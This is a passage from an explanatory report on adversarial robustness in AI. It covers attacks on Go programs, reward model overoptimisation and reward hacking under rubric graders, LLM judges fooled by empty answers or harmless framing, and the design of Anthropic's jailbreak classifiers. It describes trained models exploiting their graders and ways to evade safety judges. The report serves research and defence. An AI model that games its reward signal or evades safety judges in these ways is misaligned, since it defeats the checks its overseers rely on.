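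The team blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without look-ahead, and 95.7% of games when the program used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. Against the original program at 10 million visits, the adversary won 72% of games. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

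Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo because KataGo badly misjudges one kind of position. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and an opponent with the same weakness would seldom have exploited the mistake.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from ring-shaped positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an adversary against KataGo and then KataGo against the adversary. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the original design.

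The first two defences worked against the attacks they had trained on. A KataGo trained on the ring positions never lost to the original adversary, and the program from the nine-round experiment lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had already met. New adversaries did much better:

| Defended program | New adversary's win rate | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defended program's |
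|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added, December 2023 | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Ring positions added, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 | – |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 | under 5% |

The adversary in the first row used a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other three used variations on the ring attack. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but training on one version did little to protect KataGo from the next. The vision transformer program also lost to ring attacks, even though it played at professional level.

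### Whether greater ability brings robustness

Tseng and colleagues tried to defend Go programs against attack, and none of their defences held, which suggests that skill alone doesn't make a system robust. They chose Go because it should have been one of the easiest places for a skilled system to be robust. The programs are far better than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and robustness need not reduce accuracy, since a player who can't be exploited is a better player.

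Wang and colleagues' adversary did win fewer games as KataGo looked further ahead, and raising the search from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the computing needed to attack the nine-round program. But the separately trained adversary won more than 60% of its games at 256 visits using an amount of computing that a small research group could manage, about 500 days on a single V100 (a graphics processor from 2017).

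The evidence from images is similar. Schwinn and colleagues note that attackers with white-box access could generally break undefended image classifiers completely, whatever their size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a model's size, but that figure is an average over random changes, masks and corrupted images, which are much weaker tests than a search for each model's own mistakes. Larger models seem to handle unusual inputs better, though that doesn't protect them from somebody who is looking for the inputs they handle worst.

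All the Go adversaries trained against a frozen program that they could query without limit. Keeping the program private and updating it often would make this training harder. But Wang and colleagues' adversary also worked against other superhuman Go programs it had never trained on, and human experts learned to beat several of them with the same strategy, without a computer's help.

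## Reward models used as training targets

The Go adversaries improved by playing a frozen program many times and keeping whatever won. Developers train chatbots in much the same way, with a reward model in place of the Go program. The developers want better answers, but training reinforces anything that raises the score, including answers that the reward model rates too highly by mistake.

### From comparisons to a score

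In the standard method, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model is a language model altered to output a single number, and developers adjust its weights to minimise

L = −E [ log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)) ]

where x is the prompt, y₁ the answer people preferred, y₂ the one they rejected, R the score and E the average over all the comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the reward model gives a 73% chance to the choice people made, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Only differences count, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself.

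The second stage trains the chatbot to maximise

E [ R(x, y) ] − λ · KL

where y is now the chatbot's own answer, KL measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point, and λ sets how heavily that movement counts against it. In each round the chatbot answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well.

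The comparisons cover only the kinds of answers that people saw. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model that predicts people's choices well on those answers may do badly on later ones, because training changes the chatbot's answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. That error does little harm while apologies are rare, but training the chatbot on those scores can make them common.

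### How the true score rises and falls

Measuring how much optimisation a reward model can withstand requires knowing the true quality of the answers at every stage, and asking people that often is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised against the proxies.

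"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) compares two ways of optimising against a proxy reward model, which was trained on labels from a "gold" reward model standing in for human judgement. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the answers to get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

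Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the optimised model π and the starting model π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)], over all possible answers y

This is the average, over the answers the optimised model gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. It starts at zero. If every answer the model now gives is ten times as likely as before, it equals log 10, or 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n selection there is an exact formula:

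KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 1,000 this gives about 5.9 nats. The gold scores followed simple curves when plotted against the square root of the divergence, d = √KL, which is about 2.4 in this case. The fitted curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

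Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The gain falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The gain falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, and reaches zero at about 24 million. Overoptimisation by selection is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of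 the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and found that it still fitted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, so those methods don't avoid overoptimisation.

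Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model being trained mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A model with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with a higher gold score. The two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

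The main weakness of the experiment is that it uses a gold model in place of human judges. People make mistakes that a gold model doesn't, and they sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. The curves show the gap between a proxy and its source of labels, and don't include any additional gap between the labels and what people actually want.

### Why the shape of the error matters

Random noise in the proxy score can explain part of the loss in these experiments. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus noise, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to be high. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of each gain in the proxy score reflects a gain in the true score. In this case the proxy overstates the improvement, but the true score never falls. Gao and colleagues attributed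 the fall seen in the experiments mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its score had stopped tracking quality.

Noise in a reward model can do much more damage if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point in KL divergence and becoming no more useful.

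A model can raise its average reward while staying close to the starting model by very occasionally giving a vastly overrated answer. Suppose the starting model gives an answer overrated by more than t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. For t = 1,000, that is one answer in a billion. If training raises the share to one in 100, the average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000 and a share of one in 100,000, the reward rises by the same amount and the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. A penalty on KL divergence does little to prevent such a change. If the probability were e^−t instead, which is a light tail, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats however large t was.

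Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true quality grow without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so at least one of these conditions must fail in practice. Independence is the most likely to fail, and Kwa and colleagues themselves doubted that it holds.

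They also scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for overrated text found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best find 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. The theorem shows only that bad low-divergence policies exist, and training may never find them. Catastrophic failure of this kind is therefore more a possibility for future reward models than a description of present ones. Capping the score any single answer can receive would prevent it, though ordinary overoptimisation would remain.

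### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect. It made training converge sooner but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. Knowing when to stop is difficult because α and β are estimated from gold scores, which a real project does not have.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust them only where they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds, then used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Best-of-n selection showed no overoptimisation even with 12,500 answers. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the training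 labels were wrong. Reinforcement learning still overoptimised unless the team added a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

An ensemble of reward models can't correct a mistake that all its members share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found several such mistakes, even in ensembles whose members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from raw text). Those ensembles did better than ones whose members differed only in the final stage of training, but training against them still exploited their shared errors.

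Adversarial training, the most durable defence for image classifiers, also helps here. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. According to human raters, between 79% and 100% of these attacks succeeded against three leading reward models. One reward model gave high scores to answers without punctuation, and another to answers with gibberish in the middle. The team then added about 1,000 of the adversarial answers to the training data as rejected examples and repeated the process.

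After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and chatbots trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, and the procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) likewise found that chatbots trained on hardened reward models drifted less and ended up better. The Go results suggest that hardened reward models may still be vulnerable to new attacks, since KataGo also withstood the adversaries it had trained against but lost to new ones. Bukharin and colleagues' method also misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly.

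The last remedy is to collect fresh labels as the chatbot changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should be worth. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, adding up their gains gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the improvement is βd log k. At the old peak the score was βd, and three rounds would therefore slightly more than double it. This is a prediction rather than a measurement. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became very short.

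### DeepSeek's two answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek used no neural reward models when it trained its models on reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that models tended to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them would use a lot of computing power and complicate the process. Instead, a program applied fixed rules, comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer or running the model's code against a set of tests. A model called R1-Zero trained this way for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

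Rules can't judge whether a general answer is helpful, so DeepSeek used a learned reward model for this when training the finished model, R1. The company built 66,000 comparisons by having another of its models judge each pair four times, kept only clear differences, and made sure that the preferred answers were not longer overall. Despite these precautions, training for longer on this reward raised the reward but lowered the model's performance on competitive programming problems. As a form of early stopping, DeepSeek therefore used the learned reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage.

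By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had started using a learned judge to train models to reason. A mathematical proof may have no final answer to check, and a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model as a verifier, which reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. They rewarded the verifier for matching the scores that mathematicians had given to a sample of proofs.

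The verifier could still give a bad proof the right mark while listing flaws that did not exist. The team therefore added a second learned judge, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the listed flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The team then trained the proof-writing model on the verifier's marks. The model also had to assess its own proof, and 24% of its reward depended on how honest and accurate that assessment was.

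As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples, so the team labelled new proofs between rounds. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every flaw it reported. A proof got a low mark if enough of the reported flaws were confirmed and full marks if none were. The team sent unclear cases to mathematicians or dropped them. In the last two rounds this process replaced human marking entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with experts' in spot checks, but they give no figures.

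The best evidence that the verifier remained reliable under this training is that mathematicians also marked the model's top-scoring proofs. They found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90. For each problem, the system had generated and refined a large pool of proofs, stopping if one passed all 64 of its checks. The proofs that passed were correct even after this heavy selection on top of training.

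The contests contain only a few dozen problems, however, and Shao and colleagues publish no curve comparing the verifier's marks with experts' marks during training. Their in-house comparison with rival models is much weaker evidence because it used the same verifier that had trained their own model. Proofs also suit a learned judge unusually well, because a flaw is either there or not, and a reader can often confirm it once it is pointed out. Software that checks formal proofs removes the remaining uncertainty, but only for proofs written in its own language.

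### Grading by rubric

Medical advice and scientific explanations have no proof to check, so developers have turned to rubrics. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, such as naming a drug's main side effect. A language model prompted as a grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, so no answer can earn the extreme rewards that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

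*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such graders remain when a model is trained against them. The team trained the same small model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models that were not used in training served as a reference panel. At regular checkpoints, the team counted how many of the grader's newly credited criteria all three panel models rejected.

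| Grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

One grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, but most of the new credits it gave during training were wrong. The harm also showed up on an independent medical benchmark, where the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. Larger trained models exploited the grader about as much as the small one did, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

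The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both graders gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. Prompted graders have other faults, which matter even when nobody trains on their scores.

A better grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The panel and the rubric-free judges are language models, so neither is ground truth, although panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

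Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment that plants known biases in a grader, so that researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them.

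### Longer runs

Training on learned judges now works for longer than it did in 2022, but the longest successes have depended on replacing the judge or limiting its use. Mahmoud and colleagues kept a strong grader fixed, and overall quality was still improving under it. Their runs were much shorter than R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, though, so the result doesn't show what would happen with the same grader over thousands more steps. Even in these runs, a steady 15–28% of the new credits the grader gave were wrong, so training was rewarding some errors throughout.

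A long training run can also go wrong without a learned judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a model to search for information and answer questions, with separate points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. The model earned those points while its accuracy on unseen questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Separate points for format don't always reduce accuracy, since R1-Zero's rules gave format the same weight as correct answers and its accuracy still rose.

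The training score doesn't show when a run has gone wrong. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it was highest at or near the last checkpoint, including the two in which the panel's score had peaked much earlier. They found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and the team measures how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks, and stops shrinking when the model is learning only to raise the grader's score. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Four runs on one small model are weak evidence that the measure is reliable, and it can't detect faults in the rubric itself.

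Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold for models capable of manipulating the proxy on purpose. The models they trained were not capable of this and found the proxy's errors by chance.

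## Language models as judges of answers

The rubric graders in those training runs were general language models prompted with grading instructions. Developers also use such models, known as LLM judges, to compare chatbots, screen messages and decide whether an attack on a chatbot has worked.

An LLM judge receives one long text containing the grading instructions, the original request, the answer to grade and sometimes a correct answer for reference. It may give a mark out of ten, pick the better of two answers, or reply "Yes" or "No". For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is harmful, the software can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two words:

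P(harmful) = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" a probability of 0.10, the result is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) point out in *AdvJudge-Zero* that this last step, which compares the two words, is a linear classifier, because the gap between their scores (logits) is a weighted sum of the model's final activations.

A classifier built for one task may also be a language model. The HarmBench classifier, for example, is a model with 13 billion weights, trained on labelled examples to recognise harmful answers. Changing what it looks for requires new examples and more training, whereas anyone can change an LLM judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt. But that prompt contains both the instructions and the answer, so wording in the answer can influence the verdict. Many papers call both kinds of model "LLM judges", which makes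 their results easy to misread.

### Judges that score attacks

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack got a harmful answer. People can't read thousands of answers for every experiment, so an automated judge normally decides which answers are harmful. For instance, the jailbreak results in Kaneko and Baldwin's query experiments depended on a commercial moderation system. The red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers also needed a way to grade how much detail an answer gave.

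Much of the evidence is circular, because a claim that one learned judge resists attack often relies on the verdicts of another, which may have similar weaknesses. The second judge makes attacks look stronger than they are when it flags harmless answers, and makes defences look stronger than they are when it misses harmful ones.

An attack can also end up optimising against the judge that scores it. Some attacks generate thousands of answers and count as successful if the judge flags any of them, so each extra answer adds another chance of a false positive. Others use the judge's score to guide their search.

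Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference, measured how much this matters. They tried five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. A trained judge called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. They rated only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

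The team then gave 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, to four other safety judges. The judges averaged less than 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. For one judge and one attacked model, the chance that a random harmful answer scored higher than a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

However, these cases were unusually hard. StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless answer in the test, and the sample left out the plain refusals that judges tend to get right. All four judges were also trained safety models, so the result doesn't measure how well a prompted general model would do.

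The HarmBench classifier's accuracy depends heavily on which answers it judges. It was right 90% of the time on the data set built to validate it, and 83% of the time on another set that Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used in *Know Thy Judge*. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy was 45% on one model's answers and 58% on another's, even when the "attack" was just asking the harmful question repeatedly. Those requests were not disguised, so the low accuracy is probably due largely to the selection of answers that another judge had flagged.

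Researchers measuring an attack's success rate count a success whenever the judge flags an answer, so the flagged answers are the ones to check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected the rates by multiplying them by the share of flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that tried each request up to 10,000 times from the highest success rate to the lowest. People also rated answers from early and late in the attacks' searches as about equally harmful, so some of the extra optimisation did little except produce more flags.

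The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged answer is harmful is 22% with one flag, 71% with five and 92% with ten. Errors on similar answers are unlikely to be fully independent, so extra flags probably raise the chance by less than this.

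### Two kinds of judge, two kinds of failure

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Yang Gao, 2026; not the Gao who studied reward models) compared the HarmBench classifier with three LLM judges on 596 human-labelled answers. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. The counts imply that about 270 of the answers (45%) were harmful, and the success rates in the table follow from that figure. The last column gives the share of correct flags that a judge withdrew when Gao added harmless framing without changing the harmful text.

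| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report (true rate 45%) | Correct flags lost to harmless framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 57% of 175 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 83% of 47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 100% of 16 |

The trained classifier flagged too much and the LLM judges missed too much, so the same answers could support an attack success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge.

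The LLM judges and the trained classifier also failed under different attacks. Harmless framing easily fooled the LLM judges but seldom fooled the trained classifier. With white-box access to the trained classifier, Gao ran a gradient search that removed 21 of 30 confident, correct flags within 50 steps. Two people checked 80 of the altered answers that had fooled a judge and, after settling their disagreements, rated all 80 as still harmful.

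The study has a single author and some very small samples, including the 16 answers behind the 100% figure. The LLM judges were small open models, and Gao had not tuned their prompts, so a recall of 0.06 is weak evidence of how a leading model with a carefully written prompt would perform. The trained classifier also had an advantage, because the test used its own validation set.

Other trained classifiers have done much worse against harmless framing. Eiras and colleagues tested four on 100 answers. The one that was most accurate on unmodified answers, at 93%, missed every harmful answer once the team surrounded the answers with harmless text. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 94% as the added text grew longer. Even rewriting answers as stories raised its miss rate to 36%, although the rewriting wasn't meant to fool anyone and people gave the rewritten answers the same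 labels as the originals.

### What a correction can repair

In Gao's data, multiplying the HarmBench classifier's reported success rate by its precision gives 44% (53% × 0.835), very close to the true 45%. The same correction lowers Qwen2.5-7B's reported rate from 8.4% to 7.9%. It removes false positives but doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

Precision also depends on what share of the answers are harmful. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If a new attack succeeded only 5% of the time and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the measured success rate would be about 20% and precision would fall to 24%. Multiplying the measured rate by the old precision would still give about 17%.

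A better correction uses recall, s, and the false positive rate, q. The judge's reported rate, r, combines correct and incorrect flags:

r = πs + (1 − π)q

where π is the true success rate. Solving for π gives

π = (r − q) / (s − q)

With r = 0.20, s = 0.974 and q = 0.16, this recovers the 5%. But it works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones, and an attack may change those rates. It is also unreliable when the judge performs close to chance, because s and q are then nearly equal. If s is 0.60 and q is 0.50, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

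The safest way to find s and q is to have people label a sample of answers from the same attack on the same model. Estimating a precision of about 80% to within five points requires labelling roughly 250 flagged answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy varied with both the attack and the model, so its 20 combinations would need about 5,000 labels for precision alone. Measuring recall takes more labels, because people must also read answers that the judge passed. When real successes are rare, they must read many of these answers to find the few successes that the judge missed.

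### High marks for empty answers

Language models used as judges also make mistakes that hardly any person would. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, gave the same irrelevant reply to every question in three popular chatbot tests, all graded by a version of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, that reply had a win rate of 86.5% after the usual adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The reply took deliberate design and a search of a few hundred steps, whereas ordinary persuasive text won less than 1% of comparisons.

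*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness, found by accident. A model being trained on an LLM judge's verdicts began giving only short phrases with no solution in them, and the judge kept marking these as correct even though it had been given the correct answer. Later tests used ten answers with no solution, on five sets of questions. On average, GPT-4o marked them as correct 15% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and the open model Llama 3 70B 81%.

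One possible explanation is that the judge works out its own solution and then grades that. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, calls this the root cause. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt and left only the answer and the reference, the error rate of Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from their failed training run, fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic. On broader reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, and judging those answers correctly often requires the question.

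Retraining worked better. The team added 20,000 empty answers, labelled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The retrained judges almost never accepted the ten test answers, none of which had appeared in training, and the smaller judge's verdicts matched people's about as often as GPT-4o's did. Li, Wu and Liu later searched for new empty answers and found that a retrained judge still accepted at least one from a large pool on 2% to 10% of questions. That judge never accepted a real but incorrect solution with the same text attached.

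The retraining experiment is more encouraging about judges used as training targets. With the original judge, 5 of 10 training runs on one set of mathematics problems collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted, but none did with the retrained judge. That is a better result than the Go programs achieved against new adversaries, though the test was easier because these runs could only find a weakness by chance, while the Go adversaries were trained specifically to find one.

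### One judge, two tasks

A judge that withstands attacks on one task may not withstand them on another. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges against the same attacks. Five were LLM judges, including GPT-6 Astra, and two were small trained classifiers. The eighth was Jev, which takes a list of questions from a developer and returns a probability for each possible answer, without writing any text.

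Jev comes from TypeSafe AI, which Diogo Almeida, formerly of OpenAI, founded in 2024 with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev opened to early users on 15 September 2026. Researchers at Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory in China ran the comparison, so the results don't come from the company selling the product.

On input moderation (screening users' requests for harm), Jev was the most resistant to attack of the six judges. The most effective attack made Jev pass 9% of the requests it had originally blocked, compared with 56% for GPT-6 Astra and 15–28% for three GLM models from China. The gap between Jev and two of the GLM models could be chance. Some of the passes may also have been reasonable, because the attack made the requests milder and the study didn't check how a chatbot would have answered them. Jev was also stricter than the LLM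 judges, wrongly flagging 27% of harmless requests compared with their 9–17%.

The judges' ranking reversed on phishing emails. With no attack, Jev caught 62% of them, about the same as the two GPT judges, while the GLM models caught 77–81%. In the moderation test, false claims that the content had already passed a check never got a harmful request past Jev. Of the phishing emails each judge had flagged, the most effective version of this claim got 29% past Jev, 33% past GPT-6 Astra and 8–11% past the GLM models.

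Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that Jev does well when it can check a message against a clear rule, such as whether it asks for something on a list of harms. Identifying phishing requires weighing the sender, links, tone and urgency together, so a false claim can more easily change the verdict. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one collection of English emails. The 29% is a share of only 62 emails, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 40%.

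The study's largest effect was on Llama Guard 3, one of the trained classifiers. Adding a single sentence made it miss 62% of the phishing it had previously caught. The same sentence had no effect on Jev, and it made the other trained classifier flag more in a test for planted instructions. A single overall score would hide these differences, so a judge's robustness has to be measured on the task it will do.

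### More reasoning and more judges

Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict can make it either harder or easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues had two judges reason step by step five times and take the majority verdict. The share of empty answers accepted fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B, but rose from 13% to 40% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Both models date from 2024 and weren't trained to reason at length as newer models are, so the experiment doesn't show how much reasoning helps a current judge.

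A panel of different judges, like an ensemble of reward models, can outvote a mistake only if most of its members don't share it. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, as on the hardest attacked answers, the majority is right 57% of the time.

The safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shared many of their mistakes. On several types of request, they agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. On answers that all the other judges had misjudged, the accuracy of three of the judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

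Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of leading models had a better record, but its agreement with people on ordinary answers doesn't show how it would do on answers optimised to fool a similar judge.

Human labels are the best check on all of these judges, but people can make the same mistakes. Gao's two annotators labelled the 80 altered answers and disagreed about five. In two of those five cases, the harmless framing that had fooled the judges also misled one of the annotators.

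## Jailbreak detectors

The safeguards on a public chatbot have to judge each exchange while the user waits. Nearly all the traffic is innocent, but anyone with an account can attack the safeguards. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the strongest evidence that a learned classifier can do this job. Outsiders have spent thousands of hours attacking successive versions for prize money, and Anthropic has published counts of what they found.

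### Written rules and synthetic examples

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but jailbreaks often defeat that training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added separate classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English for which content is allowed and which is forbidden. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid content about buying or purifying restricted chemicals but allow school chemistry and the properties of household products.

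The team then generated training examples with a language model that had no safety training, so it would answer harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. The model produced requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. For variety, the team translated and reworded these examples and put some of them into known kinds of jailbreak. They also added ordinary harmless text to keep false positives down. Developers can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks. But the examples contain only the disguises that the developers thought of or their models produced.

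The 2025 system had two classifiers, both language models retrained for the task. The input classifier read the user's prompt. The output classifier scored the answer as the chatbot wrote it, and stopped the answer if the score passed a threshold. It therefore had to predict, after each token, whether the complete answer would be harmful.

Once the classifier stops an answer, it can't take the decision back, so the score that matters in use is the highest one so far. Training on that maximum from the start can be unstable, because the model then learns from only one token in each answer. The team instead moved towards it gradually:

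p = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s₁, …, s_t)

where s_t is the score after t tokens, p is the prediction that training corrects, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

### What the 2025 tests covered

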